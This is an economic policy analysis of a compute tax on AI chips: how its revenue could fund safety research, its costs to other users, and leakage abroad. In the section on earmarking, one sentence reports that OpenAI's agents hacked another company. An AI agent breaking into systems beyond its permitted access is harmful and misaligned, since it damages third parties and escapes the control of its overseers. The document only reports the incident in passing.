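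Founders are scarce too. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, was advertising for people to start new organisations. Its *Project Tailwind* (2026) invites readers to solve one of the "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Astral Codex Ten reports that the project offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation around it. Funding fifty organisations at the full $20 million would take $1 billion, less than 1 per cent of the lowest levy revenue in the 100 per cent row.

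AI policy has a similar bottleneck. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington are ready to use the money that newly rich AI employees will want to give, and that too much money through too few groups could provoke a backlash. A government wouldn't normally spend tax revenue on lobbying itself, so the warning applies to a compute tax only by analogy. But a safety fund that had to spend billions quickly would also tend to give most of it to the few existing organisations.

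ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* finds that independent safety research in China, by contrast, has almost no funding because the rules on charity make independent organisations hard to fund, even though the country has 539 billionaires. A Chinese compute tax could pay for more safety research, but the state would decide who did it. American tax revenue would probably not reach these researchers.

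As a rough illustration, suppose safety research grew to 10,000 researchers, an arbitrary but ambitious target that is 25 times the number in 2022. If each cost $400,000 a year in pay and used $600,000 of compute, the total would be $10 billion a year, or 8 per cent of $125 billion.

The larger sums could only be spent on compute. Suppose the elasticity is 1, a 100 per cent levy raises $250 billion, and the government spends all of it on untaxed chips for safety research. The government would buy exactly as many chips as the companies gave up, so factories would make the same number as before and safety researchers would have half of them. There aren't enough safety researchers to use that many chips today, but that would change if AI systems could do safety research themselves.

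### Grants, compute and institutes

The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute set up for research in fields from cryptography to game theory, is a working model for grants. It has more than £27 million and typically gives projects between £50,000 and £1 million, sometimes with access to computing, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI contributed without a say in which projects won, so a fund can take an AI company's money and still choose projects independently. But spending £1 billion in grants of that size would require finding and reviewing at least 1,000 good projects.

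Outside researchers also need compute, and the amounts on offer are small. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety work on open-weight models, which anyone can download. At $2 a chip-hour, $50,000 would buy 25,000 hours, enough to run about three chips for a year. A public programme with $1 billion could run about 57,000 chips for a year. Universities would need this help more under a compute tax, because they would otherwise have to pay the higher price themselves.

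Some safety questions can only be studied on the labs' best models, and compute alone doesn't give outside researchers access to those. Labs might provide access as part of a deal. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a trade association's summary of the UK Budget, reports that the country's new biosecurity programme will get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. A compute tax law could let labs pay part of their bill in compute or model access for independent researchers, although labs would have an incentive to overstate the value of what they provided.

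Public institutes could use the revenue to employ more researchers directly, but they need influence as well as money. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, told Congress that it is hard to recruit experts who could earn far more in the private sector, FedScoop reports. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the US centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but the White House removed its new director four days after he started, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. Neither the labs nor other parts of the government have to listen to it. The British institute has almost six times the money, more than three times the staff and more influence across government. Raising the US centre's budget to $100 million would help it hire, but wouldn't by itself give it more influence.

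Auditors would be the cheapest item and should probably be funded first. A hundred of them would cost about 0.03 per cent of $125 billion.

The law would also need to define the fund's purpose narrowly. The UK's 2026 package for AI security was worth more than £415 million, according to techUK, but only £120 million of it went to the AI Security Institute. The rest went to biosecurity and cyber defence. Those may be excellent uses of the money, but if revenue from a compute tax meant to fund research on controlling advanced AI were divided the same way, less than a third would go to that research.

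### Safety research or capabilities research?

Funders often struggle to tell whether a project makes AI safer or only makes it a better product. According to the AI Futures Project, this is because researchers know much more about their own work than a regulator does, and because most research probably does both. For example, a method for making a model follow complicated instructions makes it less likely to do something its users didn't want, and also makes it a better product. A grant-maker has the same problem as the auditor of a tax return, and once safety work attracts billions of dollars, people will describe more of their work as safety.

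The AI Futures Project proposes requiring labs to publish their work instead of trying to separate safety research from capabilities research. Under its plan for a minimum share of lab compute for safety, labs would publish the results of everything they ran on that compute, and all the code except for approved exceptions, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors to approve more redactions. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any progress on capabilities got published. A lab that used this compute for capabilities research would bear the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

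Suppose an experiment costs $10 million and would save the lab $12 million in its own training costs. If the lab kept the experiment secret, it would also gain a lead over its rivals worth $20 million.

| Who pays, and what happens to the result | Lab's gain |
|---|---|
| Lab pays, result stays secret | $22 million |
| Lab pays, lab publishes | $2 million |
| Grant pays, lab publishes | $12 million |

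Having to publish the results removes most of the lab's reason to run the experiment if the lab is paying for it. If tax revenue pays, the lab still gains $12 million, so the publication rule is weaker for grants than for the labs' own compute. It is weaker still for universities, because academics want to publish regardless of their topic. A grant-maker would therefore still have to judge the content of proposals, although publication would let other researchers check those judgments afterwards.

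Publication also has drawbacks. The AI Futures Project points out that a lab might refuse to use its best code and algorithms in safety experiments if publication would reveal them, and we would then learn less from the experiments about the systems that matter most. Publishing capabilities discoveries would also give them to every competitor, including those in other countries. Partly for this reason, the group would have the United States publish only its safety research unless there is an international agreement.

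It therefore suggests first requiring labs to set aside about 5 per cent of their compute for safety research, little enough that it would do no great harm if all of it went to capabilities in practice. Once the rules seemed to produce safety progress without much capabilities progress, the share could rise to about 25 per cent. A tax-funded programme could also start with a small budget and grow only after auditors had looked at what the money produced.

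Even genuine safety research may speed up capabilities. When the AI Futures Project modelled its plan, it assumed that safety work using 25 per cent of a lab's compute would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent spent directly on them, so about a fifth of the safety compute would in effect go to capabilities. The same spillover would weaken the levy in the example where the government spent $250 billion on chips for safety. If the companies had used all their chips for capabilities, the levy would have cut capabilities compute by half, but the spillover would reduce the cut to 40 per cent. The one-fifth share is an assumption, and nobody has measured it. The possible spillover is still a reason not to spend all the revenue on compute, even if researchers could use it.

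### Reserving the revenue

Earmarking means reserving a tax's revenue for a named purpose. Faivre and Cen argue that a tax on the AI sector would provide steady funding for oversight. A levy on chip sales might be less steady than they hope. Sales are now growing by 110 per cent a year, but if they fell by 80 per cent instead, sales revenue would drop from $215 billion to $43 billion.

A fall of that size is possible. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the value or revenue of the frontier labs is to drop by about 80 per cent within two years. One commenter said that Claude had put the probability at 10 per cent, but that their own guess would have been higher. Chen thinks the big safety donors are heavily exposed to AI as well. Stan gives the example of Redwood Research, one of the two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents hacked another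 company. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and the next wave of such grants depends on the AI companies' share sales.

A compute tax would make safety funding depend on chip sales instead of AI valuations, but the two would probably fall together. The tax could also reduce donations. If it lowered the value of AI companies by a fifth and giving fell in proportion, Berger's $40 billion would shrink by $8 billion. Another comment in Chen's post suggests that losing funding might not matter much, because safety funding is less valuable if AI has stalled. That argument is weaker if chip sales collapse but the labs keep developing AI with the chips they have.

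Existing earmarked levies have had similar trouble. The US Crime Victims Fund uses fines and penalties to pay for compensation and services for crime victims. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* makes $1.95 billion available from the fund, but says that the committee "remains concerned about the health" of the fund and its ability to support victims in future. The amount the government collects in penalties doesn't necessarily match what victims need. Congress also decides how much of the money to release, so the fund is still subject to ordinary budget politics despite the earmark.

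As a remedy, the committee told the Justice Department to keep reminding prosecutors that they can direct fines and penalties to the fund. That is reasonable, but it shows how a service can come to depend on the behaviour that pays for it. California's tobacco tax has the same tension, because every smoker who quits reduces the income of schools' anti-tobacco programmes. Safety institutes funded by a chip levy would lose money whenever the levy slowed chip purchases, and their managers might start to prefer a rate that kept the industry growing.

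Earmarked money can also displace other funding. If the US centre received $100 million from a levy, Congress could end the $10 million it now provides, and the centre would gain only $90 million. That would be a small loss, but private donors might withdraw too. If the levy provided $2 billion a year and donors moved $1.5 billion of their giving to other causes, the field would gain only $500 million. Displacement is hard to measure because nobody can observe what legislators and donors would have given without the levy.

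Most of these problems are smaller if the law reserves a fixed sum instead of a percentage. A $10 billion budget would take 2.5 per cent of the revenue at an elasticity of 0.3 and 8 per cent at an elasticity of 2. Researchers would get the same amount either way and would have no stake in how many chips companies bought, unless revenue fell below $10 billion. Alternatively, the government could save the first year's revenue. A $125 billion fund that paid out 5 per cent a year would provide $6.25 billion, more than three times what donors expected to give in 2026, and the payments would continue even if the government repealed the tax.

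Deciding how to use the rest of the money brings back the conflict between slowing AI and raising revenue. A treasury that received $200 billion a year from chip sales would have a strong interest in keeping those sales high, even if safety researchers didn't. Returning the surplus to the public in equal payments would give officials less reason to protect chip sales, but voters might come to depend on the payments.

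### Tax credits and penalties

A government could encourage safety research through the tax system without taxing compute. *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a proposal from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give AI developers a 25 per cent tax credit for spending on safety and security research. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings with redactions where security required them, and maintain a public plan for handling dangerous capabilities. The credit would end after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

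The size of the incentive depends on whether the proposed credit reduces a company's tax bill or its taxable income, which the proposal leaves open. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel gives the example of an imaginary developer that earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. The credit is based on a quarter of that spending, or $10 million. An ordinary tax credit would take $10 million off the company's tax bill, but Haykel describes the $10 million as income exempt from tax. At the US corporate rate of 21 per cent, that would save the company only $2.1 million, about 5 per cent of what it spent on the research.

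The rule about spending more each year could also reward companies for shifting spending between years. A company that spends $40 million every year gets no credit, because it never exceeds its baseline. If it instead spends $30 million one year and $50 million the next, it earns a credit of $12.5 million on the second year's spending without doing more research in total. Comparing spending with a three-year average would make this shifting less profitable.

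The list of eight qualifying research areas could again let companies relabel ordinary product work as safety research. It includes data privacy, human-AI collaboration, and model robustness, and companies already do a lot of this work to improve their products. Requiring publication would discourage some relabelling, and should work better here than with a full grant because the company would still pay most of the cost itself.

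Unlike the compute tax, a credit does not slow development, and it costs the government money. It also gives little help to a company without profits, which has no income tax bill to reduce. Haykel suggests letting such companies claim the credit as a refund or sell it. Attaching it to a compute tax would be simpler, since a lab owes compute tax whether or not it makes a profit. In the earlier example return, the lab's untaxed research cost about $80 million a quarter. If all of it qualified, a 25 per cent credit would take $20 million, or 1.5 per cent, off a bill of $1.32 billion. The tax would therefore slow development almost as much as before, and each extra dollar of safety research would cost the lab 75 cents.

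Eyal and Arbel would fund public safety research from penalties on companies that don't comply, so the research budget would have the same weakness as the Crime Victims Fund, to a greater degree. If every company complied, there would be no money for research, even if the research was unfinished. A compute tax avoids this because compliant companies pay it too. Eyal and Arbel also propose credits for consumers who buy safe AI products. These could move customers towards safer companies if somebody could certify which products were safe, but they would also make AI cheaper to buy and so increase the income that pays for the next models.

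## What would the tax cost everyone else who uses AI chips?

Some of the money from a levy on every AI chip would go to safety researchers, but many of those paying it, such as hospitals, weather services, advertisers and start-ups, would have nothing to do with frontier development. Economists also have an argument against taxing inputs to production, such as chips, that isn't specific to AI.

### Why economists avoid taxing inputs

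Compute is mostly an input, and Diamond and Mirrlees advised taxing final purchases rather than inputs. Suppose a drug company can test a molecule with $100 of compute or $150 of laboratory work. A 100 per cent compute tax raises the cost of the first method to $200, so the company switches to the laboratory. Each test now uses $50 more of labour and materials, and the government collects nothing because the company buys no compute. A tax on the finished drug would raise money without changing how the company tests molecules.

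A tax on inputs can also grow as each seller adds its mark-up. If a cloud company pays a $100 levy and adds its usual 30 per cent, its customer pays $130 more. If that customer adds 50 per cent, the final buyer pays $195 more. Albrecht compares this with tariffs, where a 10 per cent charge on imported car parts can become a 30 per cent tax on the finished car. The Reason Foundation quotes Korinek and Lockwood likening a tax on computing resources to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

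Governments have mostly treated AI hardware as a business input. More than 35 US states give data-centre developers sales-tax exemptions or similar benefits, according to Hindustan Times' *States That Gave Data Centers Billions in Tax Breaks*. The states wanted to attract investment, but these tax breaks resemble the ones factories get on materials, which keep goods from being taxed repeatedly during production.

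The exception is an input whose use harms other people, where a Pigouvian tax makes the economy more efficient. Albrecht accepts this principle but points out that it could also justify a subsidy. Chipmakers may learn from each chip they make, which makes later chips cheaper for everybody, and AI may lead to inventions that other people profit from. Albrecht is sceptical of both kinds of claim and worries that people will end up "just asserting AI is wonderful or going to kill us".

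The exception covers only the compute that causes the harm, so a tax on every chip needs further justification. How much it needs depends on who uses the chips.

### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. The world total is less certain because it depends on how long chips take to install. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

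The table uses the earlier example of a worldwide 100 per cent levy that halves chip purchases and raises $250 billion. It assumes that buyers bear the whole levy, that they all cut purchases by the same proportion, and that the labs' share of new chips equals their share of existing ones.

| Chips in operation | Five labs' share | Levy paid by the labs | Levy paid by everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
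| 12 million | 51% | $128 billion | $122 billion |
| 16 million | 38% | $96 billion | $154 billion |
| 20 million (no installation delay) | 31% | $77 billion | $173 billion |

Some of the labs' share of the tax would also fall on serving customers. If all five divided their compute as OpenAI did, that would be half of their $96 billion. Only the other $48 billion, or 19 per cent of the total revenue, would come from the research that the tax is meant to slow.

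Suppose, using invented values, that each chip-hour of frontier research does $1.50 of harm to others and each chip-hour of any other use does 50 cents of good. If every use responds equally to price, the best single tax rate for all chips equals the average net harm per hour. Here that average is negative, so the best rate is a subsidy of about 12 cents an hour. The harm from frontier research would have to exceed about $2.10 an hour for a tax on all chips to make sense. Anyone who believes in a large risk of catastrophe would put the harm far above that.

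The labs' share of compute is rising quickly. Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, says in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that Anthropic and OpenAI are taking about 30 per cent of the compute added in 2026 and will take 40 to 50 per cent in 2027. If the other three labs kept a fifth of new compute, roughly their share at the end of 2025, everyone else's share of the levy would fall from 62 per cent to about half in 2026 and to between 30 and 40 per cent in 2027.

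Much of the remaining compute is used for ordinary commercial work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) implies that Meta used the equivalent of about 0.8 million H100s for its core business, mainly recommending posts and advertisements, though Epoch AI calls the split rough. That would be about 8 per cent of all compute outside the five labs. Other users include smaller model developers, companies running freely downloadable models, and researchers in biology and robotics. Epoch AI doesn't give a full breakdown, so its figures don't show how much compute goes to the scientific work that critics of the tax mention most.

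### Drugs, forecasts and small firms

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist, told the Wall Street Journal that a general compute tax would slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, according to PYMNTS. ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours technology, adds epidemiology to the list in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* and expects small firms to delay adopting AI because they have less money to absorb the cost. The Reason Foundation argues that inventions build on one another, so making AI more expensive would hinder current uses, such as translation and engineering, and also prevent later ones that nobody has thought of.

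The increase in cost would depend on how a user buys AI. A university that rents chips could pay up to twice as much if the price of compute doubled. A small firm that subscribes to Claude would face a much smaller increase. Anthropic spends about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute to serve customers, so passing on the full cost of a 100 per cent tax on that compute would raise its prices by about 15 per cent.

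The tax would raise the price of using freely downloadable models by a larger percentage, because competition between hosts keeps that price closer to the cost of the chips. If a host spends $1 on compute and charges $1.20, a 100 per cent tax raises its price to $2.20, an increase of 83 per cent. Few American firms would currently face that increase directly. Fewer than 6 per cent of the businesses in data from the payments company Ramp use platforms associated with such models, according to the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). A general tax would push some of those customers towards the frontier labs, which would then have more income to spend on their next models.

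The critics' case is weaker when they describe large productivity gains as though they had already arrived. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all and that its effect on national productivity appears small so far, though they think large and lasting effects are likely. A tax would therefore reduce productivity only a little today, but possibly a lot in a few years. National statistics may also miss some gains that users already get. Patel argues that customers such as the trading firm Jane Street earn far more from the models than the labs earn from them.

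### Investment, growth and share prices

American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them has reached about 2.5 per cent of GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year, according to Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). Cutting this spending would directly lower GDP by less than the amount cut, because the country imports most of the equipment and imports don't add to GDP. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* notes that American technology companies have to import basically all of the AI chips they use at home.

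Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the data-centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP. Assuming that 75 per cent of the extra spending went on imports, he found that it had raised GDP by only 0.3 per cent and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points.

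A levy that halved the whole buildout would cut spending by about 1.25 per cent of GDP, nearly the entire excess over trend. By Furman's estimate, output would be about 0.3 per cent lower, a loss of roughly $100 billion a year. The consultancy Capital Economics expects a 10 per cent annual fall in AI spending to take about 0.1 per cent off GDP growth, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. If the effect is proportional, halving the spending would take off about 0.5 per cent, somewhat more than Furman's estimate.

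A fall in share prices could do more damage. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT appeared, and shareholders spend more when they feel richer. Furman finds that the stock boom and the buildout together have raised GDP by 0.6 per cent. If both reversed, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Capital Economics is more worried. It estimates that rising share prices are adding about 0.5 per cent to growth in 2026, and that a 20 per cent fall in the market would subtract the same amount, a swing of 1 per cent. Even then, it expects a sharp slowdown and not a recession.

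A chip levy could hurt share prices without slowing AI. If Nvidia had to absorb a 100 per cent levy while chips were scarce, its gross profit would fall by about two-thirds and its shares would presumably fall too, although the labs would have as many chips as before. Big chip buyers are also vulnerable. Understanding AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now all spend more on investment than their operations bring in, so they depend on lenders and shareholders, who could be alarmed by a sudden tax. A rate that starts low and rises on a published schedule would give investors time to adjust.

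The tax would also bring gains that offset some of its costs. The US economy is already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment, with inflation above target, and Furman expects extra demand from AI to keep interest rates higher and hold back housing. Carollo and colleagues find that AI-related price rises, including for memory chips, have been large enough to push up headline inflation. A smaller buildout would relieve some of that pressure. The government would also have revenue to spend, and money given to households would probably buy fewer imports than money spent on servers.

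### Would the richest firms gain?

Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. A levy on new chips would not apply to the chips these companies already own, while a newcomer would pay it on every chip it bought.

Richer buyers would also cut back less. If the price of compute doubled, and the price elasticity of demand were 0.2 for the five frontier labs and 0.8 for everyone else, the labs would buy 87 per cent as much compute as before and other users 57 per cent. Total compute would fall by 31 per cent, with other users accounting for about five-sixths of the reduction, and the labs' share would rise from 38 to 48 per cent. If those elasticities are anywhere near right, a general levy is a very inefficient way to slow frontier development.

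Taxes on revenue can also hurt small operators. *Senator Wyden's Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, calculates that even Wyden's low single-digit rate on data-centre revenue could push total taxes above 100 per cent of profits in some parts of the country. For example, an operator that makes $4 of profit on $100 of revenue would lose $3 of it to a 3 per cent revenue tax, before paying any other tax. The operator could recover some of the loss by raising prices, as long as its competitors paid the same tax.

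Graduated rates are the usual way to limit the cost to smaller users. Wyden's draft bill has a higher rate for data centres that the largest cloud companies use, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), though the draft doesn't yet specify either rate. Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a 10 per cent tax on data-centre revenue. Charging the biggest companies more helps their smaller competitors, but many start-ups rent their chips from those companies and would pay part of the higher tax.

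Some people who fear catastrophe may not mind if the tax leaves fewer labs in the race. In Gan's racing model, adding a fourth lab made catastrophe more likely. But a start-up that wants to compete, or anyone who worries about a few companies controlling a powerful technology, has good reason to mind.

### What exemptions and refunds can fix

Exempting everyone except the frontier labs would spare universities, hospitals and weather services the direct charge and the layers of tax on what they make. It could even leave them better off. Patel thinks the price of compute, now $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt, would have to reach $25 million to $50 million for OpenAI and Anthropic to get as much as they want by 2028. The tax would make the labs bid less, leaving more chips for other buyers at lower rents.

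The exemption would be hard to keep narrow. Albrecht expects requests to exempt medical AI, climate modelling and national security, and calls each exemption "a lobbying target". An exempt company could also rent its chips to a lab, so officials would have to check who used them.

Refunds avoid some of the checking of what chips are used for. Suppose a university used a million chip-hours last year and the tax is $2 an hour. The government could send it a fixed $2 million, whatever it does this year. The university would gain nothing by mislabelling its work, and it could afford as much compute as before. But it would still save $2 in tax on every hour it gave up, so it would probably run fewer experiments and spend some of the money on something else.

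Refunds also can't make up for uses that people abandon. In the $250 billion example, users outside the five labs would have spent about $309 billion on chips without the levy. With an elasticity of 1, buyers' total loss is

loss = untaxed spending × ln(price factor)

which comes to $214 billion when the price doubles. These users pay $154 billion in tax, so a government that returned every dollar would still leave them $60 billion worse off. At a rate of 50 per cent the unrecovered loss would be only $22 billion, because the loss grows faster than the rate. Spending the money on the sector would help some users indirectly. A commentary in The Asset suggests that an AI tax could fund open-source models and safety research, much as the US petrol tax funds highways.

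Exemptions and refunds would not shorten the wait for the next generation of models. A drug company that pays no tax would still wait longer for a better model if the labs slowed down, and AI companies' shares might still fall. People who want to slow the frontier intend this delay, so the remaining question is whether it is worth these losses.

ITIF's figures allow a rough estimate. The Congressional Budget Office expects US productivity to grow by 1.4 per cent a year until 2035, and ITIF would like growth closer to the 3 per cent that was common in the 1960s. At an elasticity of 1, doubling the price of compute delays frontier progress by about 3.3 months. If AI alone would close the whole 1.6-point gap, and the gains slipped by the same 3.3 months, output would be about 0.44 per cent lower, or $150 billion a year, for as long as the delay lasted. If AI would add only 0.3 points a year,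 the cost would be about $28 billion a year.

If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the $150 billion is worth paying as long as the delay lowers the chance of one by at least 0.15 percentage points a year. Someone who accepts anything like Gan's 75 per cent scenario would think the tax clearly worthwhile, provided the delay makes AI safer, while someone who puts the whole risk at one in a million would think it absurd. The Reason Foundation and ITIF don't address this disagreement, because they are answering people who want to protect jobs or tax revenue.

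## Could one country do it alone?

Losing about $150 billion a year makes sense only if the tax delays frontier AI. ITIF argues that an American tax would not, because investment would go abroad and AI would advance at nearly the same pace. Economists use the term leakage for taxed activity moving to a place or form that the tax does not reach. US companies are already looking for data-centre sites in other countries as politicians at home push back against construction. They have recently favoured Brazil and Mexico, and the United Arab Emirates has long wanted to become a hub.

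### How a national levy leaks

Suppose that factories make a million AI chips a year and can't make more. American buyers take 700,000 of them and buyers elsewhere take 300,000, all at $30,000 each. The United States then charges a 100 per cent levy on chips that stay in the country. If the elasticity of demand is 1 everywhere, the market settles like this:

| | Price to US buyers | Chips in the US | Price elsewhere | Chips elsewhere |
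|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the levy | $30,000 | 700,000 | $30,000 | 300,000 |
| After the levy | $39,000 | 538,000 | $19,500 | 462,000 |

About 162,000 chips go to other countries, and the total stays the same. American labs can still rent those chips in Canada or the Gulf, where a new chip now costs a third less than before the tax. A lab willing to work in foreign data centres could therefore end up with cheaper computing. The move would take time, since somebody would have to build the data centres and find power for them.

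After the United States stopped companies in China from buying the best chips, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres in those countries then rented computing power to Chinese companies. A tax gives companies less reason than a ban to look for a way round it, but the episode shows that they can quite easily use chips located in another country.

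The United States could try to close this gap by extending the levy to exported chips. That would help chip designers the levy doesn't cover, chiefly Huawei. Inc. Russia compares Huawei's Ascend 980, due in 2029, with Nvidia's Rubin, already on sale. The Ascend should reach 7.2 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) in a low-precision format common in AI, against 17.5 for Rubin. If a Rubin chip cost $50,000, a buyer who cared only about computing speed would pay up to about $20,600 for the Ascend. A 100 per cent levy on Rubin, fully passed on to buyers, would raise that to about $41,100.

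Huawei would still struggle to win many buyers on price. A memory shortage has pushed the price of its current, weaker chip, the Ascend 950DT, above $37,000. But the 980 should have more and faster memory than Rubin, which matters as much as processing speed when a chip runs a finished model. So foreign buyers would probably switch to Huawei for running models for customers sooner than for training them.

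### Collecting the levy at the source

The main answer to the leakage objection is that the chips come from very few places. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, South Korean companies supply much of the memory, and the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. If the levy were due before a chip left the factory, a buyer in Canada would pay the same as one in Texas, and nobody could avoid it by moving a data centre. Sellers might absorb a worldwide levy while factories were at full capacity, so it could take years to slow frontier development.

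US law already restricts chip sales around the world. In 2023 the United States revised its foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to some goods made abroad. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that under the revised rule, an exporter anywhere needs an American licence to send controlled chips to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer's office is. The Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 that this still covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Allies have also coordinated before. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes the 2023 US limits on chipmaking equipment as an apparent attempt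 to match Japanese and Dutch ones.

A licence is easier to impose than a tax, however, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The 25 per cent tariff gets round this by routing China-bound chips through the United States, but routing all the world's AI chips that way would be slow, and buyers in every other country would be paying the US Treasury. Taiwan could more plausibly collect a worldwide levy, with the United States refusing licences to buyers who didn't pay.

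### China's own chips

A levy on allied factories would miss chips that China makes for itself. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese chipmakers' shipments of high-end AI chips to grow by more than 83 per cent in 2026, and their share of sales in China to rise from 45 to nearly 90 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026).

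Those two figures also imply that China would buy about 8 per cent fewer chips than in 2025. If sales in 2025 were 100 units, Chinese chips made up 45. An 83 per cent rise takes them to about 82, and if that is 90 per cent of the new total, the total is about 92. Meanwhile, the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide is growing 2.5-fold a year. The estimate for China leaves out smuggled chips and improvements in each chip, but it suggests that Chinese factories have so far replaced Nvidia's chips more than they have added to China's supply.

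For the next few years, a foreign lab trying to escape a levy would find few Chinese chips to buy, because production is limited. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese news report, says that Chinese factories still have no access to EUV machines and must use an older method. Huawei's Eric Xu told the company's annual conference that it has no plans for large exports because it cannot meet demand at home, though a few countries with urgent needs may get small quantities. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* (2026) reports that the company is exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt. A levy that lasted a decade would give Huawei time to expand and a guaranteed price advantage while it did.

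### Smuggled and installed chips

Smuggling is a serious problem for export bans. The *Compute Policy* page of IAPS, a Washington think tank, summarises a report that found evidence of "substantial quantities" of AI chips reaching China illegally. Smuggling would matter less for a levy collected at the factory, because the levy would already have been paid on any smuggled chip. But it would become profitable again if the levy had exemptions or different rates for different countries. A broker could buy chips tax-free for a hospital in one country and sell them to a lab in another. IAPS has designed a way to verify a chip's location that could work on existing hardware, which would help to catch such resales.

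Chips that companies already own are a bigger gap. A levy on new chips would not apply to the 2.2 million Nvidia chips that reached China in 2025. In most of the world, the stock of chips is growing so fast that old ones soon become a small part of the total, but if China's purchases are flat, its existing chips will matter for longer. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says China's ability to train larger models depends partly on how much computing its developers can get from existing Nvidia chips.

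A tax on use, or on tokens, would leak in different places.

| What happens | Levy at the factory, worldwide | Tax on compute used in the US | Token tax on US customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab moves its data centres abroad | Still pays | Escapes | Still pays |
| A lab uses chips it already owns | Escapes | Pays | Pays when it serves customers |
| A smuggler takes a chip out of the US | Already paid | Escapes | No effect |
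| A company uses Chinese-made chips | Escapes | Pays if the chips are in the US | Pays |
| A company runs a downloadable model on its own chips | Pays on new chips | Pays | Escapes |
| A lab uses compute for research | Pays on new chips | Pays | Escapes |

Irwin and colleagues favour the token tax partly because the provider owes it in the customer's country wherever the model runs, so moving the servers doesn't avoid it. They want an international register of advanced chips to help find companies that host models themselves. Although the token tax is hard to avoid, it is little use for slowing frontier development because it doesn't cover research.

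The factory levy has fewer gaps abroad but needs other governments' help. The United States could tax domestic use on its own, if it could also reach American labs' computing overseas.

### The rule on rented chips

The best evidence on whether a government can do that is a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It aims to stop Chinese companies from renting chips that they may not buy. Anyone who knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with a total of more than 12 million TPP now needs an American licence, wherever the data centre is. TPP is the measure of chip performance that the tariff also uses, and 12 million TPP equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Running nonstop, 750 H100s would use 6.6 million chip-hours a year, about a fifteenth of the 100-million-hour tax-free allowance suggested earlier for small users.

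Several of its provisions would suit a tax. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work between buildings. The limit includes computing power that reaches a Chinese company through an intermediary. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the owner starts using them for a restricted customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the operator is liable even if somebody else imported the hardware, and American-owned data centres get no exemption. If a foreign data centre won't give enough information about its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knew of a violation.

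Companies reacted within days. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and that the Chinese lab Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. It is also looking for chips to rent in Europe, so the rule's success will depend on whether European operators check their customers as carefully as the rule calls for.

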